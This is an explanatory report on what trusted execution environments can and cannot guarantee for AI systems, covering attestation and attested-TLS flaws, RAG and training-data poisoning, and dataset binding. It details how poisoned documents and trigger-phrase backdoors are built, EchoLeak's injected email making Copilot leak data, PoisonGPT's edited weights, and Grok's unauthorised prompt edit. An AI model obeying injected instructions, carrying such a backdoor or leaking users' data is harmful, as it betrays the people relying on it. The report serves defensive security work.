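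Attestation can fail if even one condition is left out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of Meta's system before launch, which found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Attestation reports originally contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. The software also relied on the patch level reported by the firmware, which compromised firmware could fake, instead of reading it from AMD's signed certificate. Meta has fixed both problems.

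### What follows from a valid report

If the hospital's key server accepts a report, the hospital can conclude that a genuine Intel processor, with firmware no older than the minimum, hosted a virtual machine that started from software with measurement m. It can also conclude that software inside this machine supplied pk after the key server chose n.

This conclusion covers only how the machine started. If an attacker exploits a bug in the assistant's database an hour later, the measurements don't change, and a new report still passes.

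It also depends on four assumptions. The hardware must be genuine and work as designed. The signing keys must not have been stolen, since anyone who holds one can forge reports. The verifier must apply the rule correctly, and its list of expected values must be right.

Ordinary bugs have weakened attestation checks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an August 2026 advisory for Cocos AI, whose AMD verifier could accept evidence with the report data empty or missing. Skipping the condition on d removed the protection against old reports. Another advisory from the same month concerns Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems. The policies it generated did not detect every substitution of a software image, so the expected values were too loose. GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) describes an earlier flaw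 in Contrast. An attacker could set up a copy of its coordinating service that passed validation while using a secret seed the attacker had chosen.

Even when all four assumptions hold, a valid report directly supports only the claim that certain code was running at launch. People often read more into it, and may conclude that the code is good, that it used certain data, or that it runs on the machine they are talking to. Only somebody who has read or tested the code can judge whether it is good. The hospital's report would be identical whether the assistant had loaded this month's guidelines or a folder of forgeries, unless the measured software also hashes what it loads and reports the result.

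### Giving a hash a meaning

A measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits, and nobody can reconstruct the program from it. If the cloud company gave the hospital both the software and the expected value, a match would show only that the company was running the software it said it would run.

The hospital avoids this problem if its engineers build the image themselves and compute the value from it. A WhatsApp user can't do that, because Meta writes the software. Publishing the source code helps only if an outsider can connect it to the hash. That is hard with ordinary builds, because compiling the same source twice can produce different bytes, for example if the compiler records the time or processes files in a different order. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets the same image and therefore the same measurement. Trail of Bits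 reports that Meta has made progress towards this but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

A public log of releases gives a weaker assurance. WhatsApp's software checks a server's measurements against a log maintained by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. Meta could still log a malicious release, and users' phones would accept it. But Meta could not create a special version to target one journalist's messages without leaving an entry that researchers could find. The log is therefore most useful if outsiders examine the entries, which they can do only if they have the software images and can relate them to source code.

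Attestation covers only what was measured. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system loaded a settings file after the hardware took the measurement. A malicious employee could have added a setting called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. That library could have copied every message to another server while the attestation remained valid. Meta's software now restricts which characters the settings may contain and checks for dangerous settings such as LD_PRELOAD. Trail of Bits recommends measuring everything the TEE loads and treating anything unmeasured as hostile.

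### An unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt

An AI system's behaviour can change without any change to its code or weights. A chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions its operator places before each conversation, is text that staff may be able to edit in minutes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

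Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks on employees' edits and a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers, and it published its prompts on GitHub. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

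If Grok had been running inside an attested TEE but fetched its prompt from a settings database for each conversation, the attestation reports before and after the edit would have been identical, as with Meta's unmeasured settings. To make the edit visible in the reports, xAI would have had to include the prompt in the measured image, or have the measured program hash each prompt and extend a runtime register with the hash before using the prompt.

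Somebody outside xAI would also have needed to hold the expected value. Without it, an outsider would have seen only one unfamiliar hash replace another, as happens with every routine update. An insider who could edit both the prompt and the company's list of expected values could also have made the two match. If the prompt had been measured and the expected value held independently, the next check would have failed. That failure would have protected users only if their software ran the check and refused to connect.

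Publishing the prompts on GitHub gives outsiders a text to compare against, but it doesn't prove that the live bot uses that text. Attestation could provide evidence that it does. Neither would help against an edit that xAI's management approved, because the company would publish the new prompt and the hashes would match.

### The machine at the other end

Even a correct report about well-understood software may not come from the machine at the other end of the connection. Research in 2026 led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that several real systems did not rule this out.

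These systems use TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In TLS 1.3, the client and server choose secret numbers x and y and send each other g^x and g^y. Both can then compute g^xy and derive their encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot. The server also signs a record of the exchange with the private key for its certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report. In the intra-handshake form, the server sends it during this opening exchange, often inside the certificate.

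SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which summarises an article in The Register, conflates two attacks from two papers. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes diversion, in which the attacker steers the client to a different server. The paper points out that Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, and so lose TLS's own check of the server's identity. A cloud administrator could start the hospital's exact image on a genuine Intel machine at home and direct the key server to it. That machine's attestation report would satisfy the whole rule, and the administrator would have physical access to the machine that received the key.

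The other attack is a relay, in which the client accepts a genuine machine's report but encrypts its data to the attacker. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven values that a server might place in the report data to bind the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevents relays.

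| Value in the report data | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce, a random number in its first message | Meta's Private Processing |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce | – |
| 3. An "early exporter", computed from the client's first message | – |
| 4. The server's public key | – |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype |
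| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard |

The test was whether both ends associate the same report with the same secret. For every report e, and all secrets x′ and y′,

(client accepts e with secret x′) ∧ (server issues e with secret y′) ⇒ x′ = y′.

The secret can be g^xy itself (level 1), the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake (level 2), or the key that encrypts the client's application data (level 3). Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. The hospital needs level 3, because its disk key travels as application data.

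A relay is easiest when the report contains only a nonce. Suppose the hospital's software had left pk out of the report, and the key server sent the disk key over the TLS connection. A cloud administrator answers the hospital's connection, opens another to the genuine virtual machine, and passes on the nonce n. The machine returns a valid report containing n, the administrator forwards it, and the hospital sends the disk key to the administrator. The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but an attacker can copy it into a second connection made at the same moment. A nonce alone therefore does not tie a report to a specific connection, although Trail of Bits had described Meta's use of the TLS nonce as doing so.

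Including the server's public key makes the attack much harder, because the attacker must also obtain the matching private key to sign the exchange with the client. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that the binding in Cocos AI reaches none of the three levels and that its security depends entirely on that key staying secret, but they add that an attacker has to break the TEE's memory isolation first. This defence is partly fair, because someone who can read keys out of the hospital's virtual machine can probably read patients' records too. But keys can leak in other ways. Sardar and colleagues mention keys that an operator supplies from outside, bugs in the program, and weak random numbers, which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return while reporting success.

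The vulnerability's entry in the US government's database is narrower than the press coverage suggests. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as local and highly complex. Edgeless Systems issued its own advisory for Contrast in July 2026. Another company, Privasys, acknowledged the flaw and switched to a different method in September, while the Consortium archived its prototype. As of September, Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable, although Meta's updated specification had moved to the sixth method.

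Steve Van Lare responded in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the research breaks one way of binding a report to a connection but leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. His company, Anjuna, sells confidential computing software, but the evidence supports him on this point because neither attack involves forging a report.

### Binding the report to the connection

Sardar and colleagues favour post-handshake attestation. The client and server complete the TLS handshake, and the server then produces a report that includes a value derived from that connection's secrets. A relay attacker has two connections with different secrets, so the report from one doesn't match the other. The researchers also devised a repair that keeps the report inside the handshake, but it reaches only level 2, where the client has not yet authenticated the server.

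If attestation happens after the connection is set up, an application might use the connection before attestation has succeeded. Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this, according to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting of *SEAT*, the working group on attested connections at the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, TLSLatch. This software attests that the server's g^y for the current connection came from inside the TEE, and it holds back the client's outgoing data until that check passes. On a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, TLSLatch completed small requests in less than half the time of an open-source alternative that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

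SEAT has not settled the matter. Its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires a protocol that binds attestation to the TLS connection and calls for formal analysis alongside the specification. Supporters of the post-handshake design asked the group in March 2026 to consider adopting it. An older intra-handshake draft was withdrawn in July, but in August Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) posted a new version of its successor, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. Sardar and colleagues object that the new draft still does not bind the report to any secret. Their objection is also an IETF draft, which anyone may submit, and the group has not endorsed it.

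None of these bindings stops an attacker from diverting the client to a genuine TEE that the attacker controls. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch for the machines it owns, so that the client can check where a report comes from as well as what software it describes. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. The hospital could similarly change its rule to accept reports only from listed chips, but it would need to get the list from somewhere, most obviously the cloud company.

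## Why correct execution does not make the input trustworthy

Suppose the hospital's key server has accepted a valid report from the right machine, the host cannot alter the assistant's memory, and a counter protects the stored files against rollback. Although all these protections have worked, the assistant still gives a nurse a dose ten times too high, because the false guideline page that the hospital's crawler collected is still in the index.

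### The argument

The measured program f takes in data D and produces output y. For the assistant, D is the nurse's question and the document collection, and y is the answer. For fine-tuning, D is the training records and y is the new weights. The argument has three premises.

1. A TEE that works as designed guarantees execution integrity, meaning that y = f(D) for the measured f and whatever D the program received.
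2. Poisoning replaces D with a hostile version, D′, before the program takes it in or at that moment.
3. The program applies the same steps to everything it has accepted, because nothing in a poisoned document labels it as poisoned.

It follows that the TEE computes f(D′) faithfully. If f(D′) is the wrong dose, then the wrong dose is the program's correct output.

The attack is also as likely to succeed in a TEE as on an ordinary server. If the attacker wants the answer a, the success rate is the probability that f(D′) = a, taken over the randomness in the language model's output. Moving the program into a TEE changes neither f nor D′, so this probability stays the same. A TEE could lower it only indirectly, by hiding something the attacker needs to write D′, such as the contents of the collection. None of the studies below reports using a TEE, but their success rates should carry over to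 one.

The hospital can challenge the third premise by building a filter into f, so that the program no longer treats every document alike. Whether this protects the assistant depends on how much effort poisoning takes and how well filters catch poisoned documents.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) measured how many texts an attacker must plant in a text collection to control one answer. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add texts to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or, as an insider, by uploading to a company's private documents. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker also has no access to the retriever, the component that finds the relevant texts. The secrecy a TEE provides would therefore not have hindered this attacker.

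A planted text P has to meet two conditions. Let 𝓔(Q; D ∪ Γ) be the k texts most similar to the question, drawn from the collection D and the set Γ of planted texts. Then

- retrieval condition: P ∈ 𝓔(Q; D ∪ Γ);
- generation condition: the language model answers R when P is its only context.

A poisoned text must rank high in retrieval and make the model give the false answer, and these goals can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would rank very high but would not change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build the poisoned text P from two pieces, P = S ⊕ I. They write I first, so that it produces the false answer, and then add S to bring the whole text close to the question without making I less effective. In the hospital example, S might be a sentence about the maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys, and I a fluent paragraph giving the wrong figure.

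With five such texts per question, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of search queries. Five rival attacks all stayed below 70%. The collection held 2,681,468 clean texts, so the attacker needed about two texts per million for each question. The collection's size gave little protection because planted texts only have to outrank the few clean texts that answer the same question.

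Later work tried to reduce the number of planted texts further. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, and reports that it outperforms existing attacks.

### A second measurement

Researchers who propose an attack have an interest in reporting high success rates, so an independent comparison is stronger evidence. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against the same system, which retrieved five texts per question and answered with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 100 target questions for each type of attack and ran each test five times. Without an attack, the system did not give the attacker's answer to any of these questions.

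Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the NQ questions, compared with 97% in the original experiment. Zhang and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the language model, since Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, which the original experiment used. On the other four standard datasets, the rate ranged from 65% to 91%. A much cruder attack, which planted a text telling the model to give a certain answer whenever someone asked a certain question, succeeded on 94% of the NQ questions. The two variants of CorruptRAG reached 89% and 88%, but the retrieval scores imply that the benchmark used several planted texts per question, so these figures don't show how well CorruptRAG works when limited to one.

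The results also depended on how many correct texts the collection contained. For most NQ questions, only one of the five retrieved texts normally contains the correct answer, which leaves room for the attacker's texts. Zhang and colleagues built expanded collections with more correct texts for each question. PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ fell to 11% with the medium expansion and 3% with the large one, while the stronger CorruptRAG variant's rates were still 50% and 20%.

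The choice of model mattered less. The planted instruction worked 83% to 94% of the time on nine of the ten models tested and 65% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates describe systems from the first half of 2025, but the results still show that adding correct documents changes D and switching models changes f. Using a TEE changes neither.

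### 250 documents in a training set

For some time, larger training sets seemed harder to poison, because earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text, which few attackers could get into a training set.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more data, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

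Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

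The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest training set, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

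An attacker could plausibly supply 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that those documents took up.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered in fine-tuning, which is the only training the hospital does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on a mixture that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor took hold, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The hospital could not dilute a few hundred forged records from its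 partner clinic by only adding more of its own letters.

The experiments show that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would reach the public in a finished product. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex ones may need more examples. A model with thirteen billion weights is also small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

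If any of these training runs had taken place in a TEE, the attestation report would have accurately described the training program, and the weights would have contained the same backdoor.

### An instruction in an email

Planted text can also contain instructions for a model. Forough and colleagues cite the 2025 exploit EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). One malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's messages and files, send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

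Isolation would have made little difference. The email arrived as legitimate input, and Copilot had permission to read the data it disclosed. A TEE would have hidden that data from the cloud provider during processing, but would not have stopped Copilot from including it in an outgoing request. Forough and colleagues state more generally that isolated memory protects prompts and documents from a privileged operator, but an agent influenced by an injected instruction can still leak them through its outputs or tool calls.

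Poisoning can expose confidential data as well as produce wrong answers. If the hospital let its assistant open web links, a false guideline page could contain an instruction to open a URL on the attacker's website with the patient's name in it. The TEE would encrypt the name in memory, but the assistant would still send it to the attacker.

Forough and colleagues add that an agent's language model chooses which tools to use based on the text it receives, so an attacker doesn't have to steal a password or forge a message. A signature on an email would show who sent it, but would not make the instruction inside any less effective.

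### A model with a backdoor before anyone measures it

Attestation can cover the weights, which are part of the program f, if the hospital measures them. However, a measurement identifies a file and does not show whether the file is trustworthy. If the supplier's model already has a backdoor when the hospital computes the expected hash, the backdoored file will match that hash and pass every later check.

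Forough and colleagues write that such a model "will attest correctly and execute faithfully" while producing manipulated outputs. This would be true even if the supplier had trained it in a TEE. If the training data was poisoned, the training machine's report would still show that the expected program produced the weights, and the hospital's report would show that the assistant is running those weights. Both reports would be valid, and together they would trace the weights from one machine to the other, but neither would reveal the backdoor.

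Testing the model before use may not reveal the poisoning either. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models refused harmful requests normally when the trigger was missing, even if a similar phrase replaced it. They also performed about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests. The hospital's doctors could ask thousands of questions about doses without ever typing the trigger.

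Forough and colleagues recommend controls outside the TEE, including reproducible builds, records of fine-tuning, and model cards (developers' descriptions of a model and its training). These help the hospital decide which supplier to trust, but a supplier who planted the backdoor could also write a reassuring model card.

### Where two surveys draw the boundary

Mo and colleagues describe this limit as an "uncontrolled input/output space". Whoever prepares the data can alter records or labels before they reach the TEE, and a dishonest server can replace the result after it leaves. A signature made inside the TEE solves the second problem if the recipient checks it.

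Inputs are harder to protect than execution. Devices can sign the data they record, but Mo and colleagues point out that people label much of the training data, and a signature can't ensure that they judge correctly. An attacker can also feed a device false data without breaking into it. For example, holding a hospital thermometer against a hot lamp produces a correctly signed reading of a fever that the patient doesn't have. Mo and colleagues call using TEEs to assure input integrity an open research question.

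Forough and colleagues instead sort the attackers into four classes and set out, for each one, how much confidential computing helps.

| Class | What the attacker controls | What confidential computing offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: external attacker | Documents, tool replies and other content the system reads | Keeps data inside the TEE secret from the infrastructure operator | Hostile content, and unsafe plans that the system carries out faithfully |
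| A2: compromised co-tenant | Another workload on the same cloud | Stronger isolation than ordinary virtual machines | Leaks through timing, shared caches and similar side effects |
| A3: malicious infrastructure operator | Hypervisor, management systems and hardware configuration | Secrecy of inputs, model and memory; execution integrity | False replies from outside services, refusal to run the program, rollback without further safeguards |
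| A4: compromised agent | One or more agents in a group that works together | Proof of which software each agent runs, and authenticated messages between them | Lies from an agent whose identity is genuine |

The survey lists these classes in order of increasing strength, measured by technical access to the system. Confidential computing exists mainly to defeat A3. It does least against A1, the attacker with the fewest privileges, because an outside contributor doesn't need technical access to mount an attack.

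The classes don't cover everyone in the hospital's case. An engineer who adds a false document with a valid login fits none of them well, and Forough and colleagues discuss the supplier of a backdoored model separately, as a supply-chain problem. Both surveys reason from the design of the technology and from other people's experiments. Their conclusion is convincing mainly because it follows from what a TEE is built to do. The poisoning experiments provide the evidence that the remaining risk is large.

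### Running the filter inside the TEE

Mo and colleagues suggest that a TEE could run software to detect fake or corrupted inputs. If g is a filter that removes suspicious documents, the measured program then computes f(g(D)) and no longer treats every document alike.

The TEE prevents a cloud administrator from switching the filter off or quietly raising its threshold so that more documents pass. The measurement records which version of the filter is in the program, so the hospital could show its partner clinic that every submission goes through the same checks. But the TEE guarantees only that the filter runs as written. A poisoned page can still reach the index if the filter misses it, and running the filter in a TEE does not change its error rates.

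Suppose the hospital collects N = 1,000,000 documents, of which n = 50 are poisoned. Its filter detects t = 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags a = 1% of the clean ones. On average, the filter produces the following result.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 9,999.5 | 10,047 |
| Passed | 2.5 | 989,950.5 | 989,953 |
| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

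The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

tn / (tn + a(N − n)) = 47.5 / 10,047 ≈ 0.47%,

or about one in 212. Clean documents are so common that even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. The hospital could delete everything the filter flags and lose 1% of its collection, perhaps including its only page on some rare condition. Or its staff could review the flagged documents. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than eight working weeks.

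The 2.5 documents that pass are the greater danger. If the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one poisoned document gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the attacker split the 50 texts evenly across ten target questions, each question has about a 23% chance of keeping at least one planted text, so on average about two of the ten will. One text is weaker than five, but CorruptRAG is designed to work with only one.

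The filter's misses may well not be independent. An attacker with a copy of the filter can rewrite one text until it passes, then write the others the same way, and all 50 might get through. Keeping the filter's code and settings secret inside the TEE would make this harder, unless the attacker can submit documents and see which ones appear in the assistant's answers.

The same filter would do much better against a training backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted. At 95% detection, it would let through 12 or 13 of 250 poisoned documents on average, and in their experiments even 100 were too few. To get 250 past the filter, the attacker would have to submit about 5,000, or 20 times as many, while an attack that needs only one text has a good chance of surviving. However, Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model a chosen response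 without including that response in the training data, so a filter that searches documents for the harmful response would find nothing.

### How well real defences perform

Some tested filters fall short of the 95% in this example. Zhang and colleagues tried seven defences against each attack in their benchmark. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on NQ, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

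| Defence | Method | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG (stronger variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts with unusually high perplexity | 60% | 94% | 89% |
| Norm filter | Removes texts whose vectors are unusually long | 61% | 94% | 89% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to judge whether the retrieved texts are helpful | 57% | 41% | 62% |
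| AstuteRAG | Merges the retrieved texts with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | Groups the retrieved texts, removes suspicious ones, then also uses the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The seventh defence, paraphrasing, hardly changed these results.

The two simple filters had no false alarms on NQ because they flagged almost nothing. Both missed every PoisonedRAG text and 94% of the planted instructions. On MS-MARCO, another standard dataset, they missed 98% of the PoisonedRAG texts. At the NQ rate, all 50 poisoned documents in the hospital's collection would pass. The perplexity filter flags unnatural writing, but PoisonedRAG's texts are meaningful sentences. Zhang and colleagues add that real collections mix many kinds of writing, so no single threshold separates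 hostile texts from merely unusual ones. The benchmark shows that success in detecting injected instructions depends heavily on the detector, although Zou and colleagues had argued that such instructions are easy to detect, citing earlier studies with high detection rates.

RobustRAG roughly halved PoisonedRAG's success rate and was even more effective against the other two attacks, but the system using it answered only 39–46% of the questions correctly. When an attacker has supplied most of the retrieved texts, combining the answers from each text does little to recover the correct one.

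TrustRAG comes closest to the filter in the example. On NQ, it missed none of PoisonedRAG's texts and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. The 3% makes TrustRAG look better than it is, because nearly all the texts retrieved in that test were poisoned, leaving few clean ones to flag by mistake. On the medium and large expansions of NQ, where many more of the retrieved texts were correct, TrustRAG missed only 3% and 2% of the poisoned texts but wrongly flagged 94% and 99% of the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues read its logs and found that it often discarded all five retrieved texts even when all of them were harmless.

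These rates apply to the handful of texts retrieved for a question, so they can't directly replace the 95% and 1% in the calculation for a million documents. They do show the drawback of using TrustRAG. When it discards every retrieved text, the language model has to answer from what it learned in training. That may work for a general-knowledge question, but the training data won't include a dose that the hospital's pharmacy committee changed last month.

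On the large expansion of NQ, TrustRAG lowered the share of correct answers from 89% to 73% without reducing PoisonedRAG's success rate, which was 3% with or without it. Where several reliable guidelines cover a dose, the hospital might do better to index them all than to add a filter like TrustRAG. But if a dose appears only on the committee's own page, no other text supports it, and five well-written forgeries could crowd it out.

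## Binding datasets and models to a computation

The attestation report for the hospital's fine-tuning run does not yet cover the discharge letters that the program reads. To include them, the program can hash the letters as it loads them, and the hardware can sign the hash along with the program's measurement. The hospital then compares the signed hash with the one it computed when it approved the letters.

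### A small tree worked by hand

A single hash of the whole dataset would show that something had changed, but not which letter. If the program instead builds a Merkle tree from one hash per letter, like the tree that protects the assistant's stored files, it can also identify the changed letter.

Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce values 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses a toy version with values from 0 to 96. Suppose the dataset has four letters, each containing only a daily dose in milligrams: 5, 10, 2 and 20. The hash of a record x is

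h(x) = (31x + 17) mod 97,

where "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Two neighbouring hashes a and b combine into

N(a, b) = (3a + 7b) mod 97.

An administrator then adds a zero to the third dose.

| Level | Approved letters | Altered letters |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 5, 10, 2, 20 | 5, 10, 20, 20 |
| Hashes of the records | 75, 36, 79, 55 | 75, 36, 55, 55 |
| Hashes of the pairs | 89, 40 | 89, 65 |
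| Root | 62 | 43 |

The root no longer matches. The hospital compares the two trees from the top down to find the altered letter. The left pair's hash is still 89, so the first two letters are intact. The right pair's hash differs, and below it the third hash has changed from 79 to 55. In a tree of a million letters, this search takes about 20 steps.

An attacker could quickly find other doses that the toy hash also maps to 62, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

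The hospital can also use the tree to prove that a record is in the dataset without revealing the others. Suppose the partner clinic wants to confirm that the hospital used its letter with the 2 mg dose. The hospital sends it the hashes 55 and 89. The clinic computes h(2) = 79, then N(79, 55) = 40, then N(89, 40) = 62, which is the published root. For a million letters, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. If records are short, the program should add a secret random number to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could try every plausible dose until a hash matched.

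### From the root to the weights

Let b be the hash of the model that the hospital downloaded, R the root of its dataset, c the hash of the training settings and w the hash of the finished weights. After training, the program places

d = H(b ‖ R ‖ c ‖ w ‖ n)

in the report's free data field, where n is the verifier's nonce. The hardware signs d together with the program's measurement m. A verifier who has the five values can conclude that program m started from model b, read the dataset with root R under settings c, and produced weights w. The hospital's model server then has to hash the weights whenever it loads them and refuse any file whose hash is not w.

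The program must train on the same bytes that it hashed. If it hashed the folder and then read the files again from the host's disk, the host could swap them in between.

Repeating a training run and comparing the weights would be a simpler check, but it rarely works because, as Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* notes, weights are generally not reproducible. Rounding on GPUs alone can make two untampered runs produce different weights. The evidence for a claim about training therefore has to come from the original run.

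### PoisonGPT and the tool that followed it

Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT* (2023), showed how easily someone can pass off altered weights as the original. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ, with the vectors u and v chosen to change what the model recalls about one subject and little else. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%.

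They uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". A press report in the AI Incident Database says the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers announced what they had done. In the same report, Huynh later called the model ["mostly an educational example with little impact"](#).

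A user who compared the file with a hash published by EleutherAI would have noticed the edit. The hash has to come from a source the user already trusts, because one from the fake page would have matched the edited file. The benchmark result shows only that one test missed one false fact, which is unsurprising because ToxiGen does not test facts about the moon.

Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which offers products for proving where models come from|

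In the article, Mithril Security also announced its answer, a tool called AICert. A developer describes a training run in a settings file, and AICert carries it out on a cloud machine with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with extend-only registers like the TDX module's. According to Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, the tool produces a model card that binds the finished weights to hashes of the training inputs. AICert records the inputs and the weights in the chip's last two registers, and the chip signs the register values.

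Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* acknowledges that users must trust AICert's own operating system image, training server and checking software. They also depend on the cloud provider, which supplies a virtual TPM. A TPM records which software started but does not hide memory from the machine's owner, so AICert constrains a dishonest model builder more than a dishonest cloud administrator.

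The company also claims that AICert lets providers prove that they did not train on copyrighted or biased data. But the certificate identifies a dataset only by its hash, so somebody still has to examine the data. A certificate for a fine-tuning run also does not show what the original model learned earlier. An attacker could obtain a valid certificate for a model like PoisonGPT by training it on forged articles about the moon landing. The certificate would identify the forged dataset, but this would help only users who could inspect it.

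### Proving a property of private data

The hospital may need to show a regulator that a fifth of its training letters concern patients with weak kidneys, without handing over the letters. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes property attestation for such cases. A measured program computes the share inside an SGX enclave, and the hardware signs the result P together with the dataset's hash, h(D). Other enclaves train a model, test its accuracy, or answer a single query, and each signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A regulator can link these signed statements by matching their hashes, and so confirm that an answer came from model w, which was trained on dataset D, which has property P.

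Laminator hashes each file while reading it into memory, so the host can't swap the file between the check and its use. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% overhead to training, 0.35% to accuracy tests and 2.05% to measuring properties of a dataset. Producing the attestation took 17 to 32 milliseconds regardless of the size of the job, and hashing accounted for most of the remaining overhead.

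These percentages are low partly because training was so slow. The larger text model had only two million weights but took about 59 hours to train on a CPU, and Laminator added 0.12 seconds. Hashing takes longer for large models. Laminator hashed the training datasets at roughly 90 to 510 megabytes per second, and at those rates, hashing the 144 gigabytes of a model with 72 billion 16-bit weights would take 5 to 27 minutes. That is short compared with training but a long wait when a server restarts.

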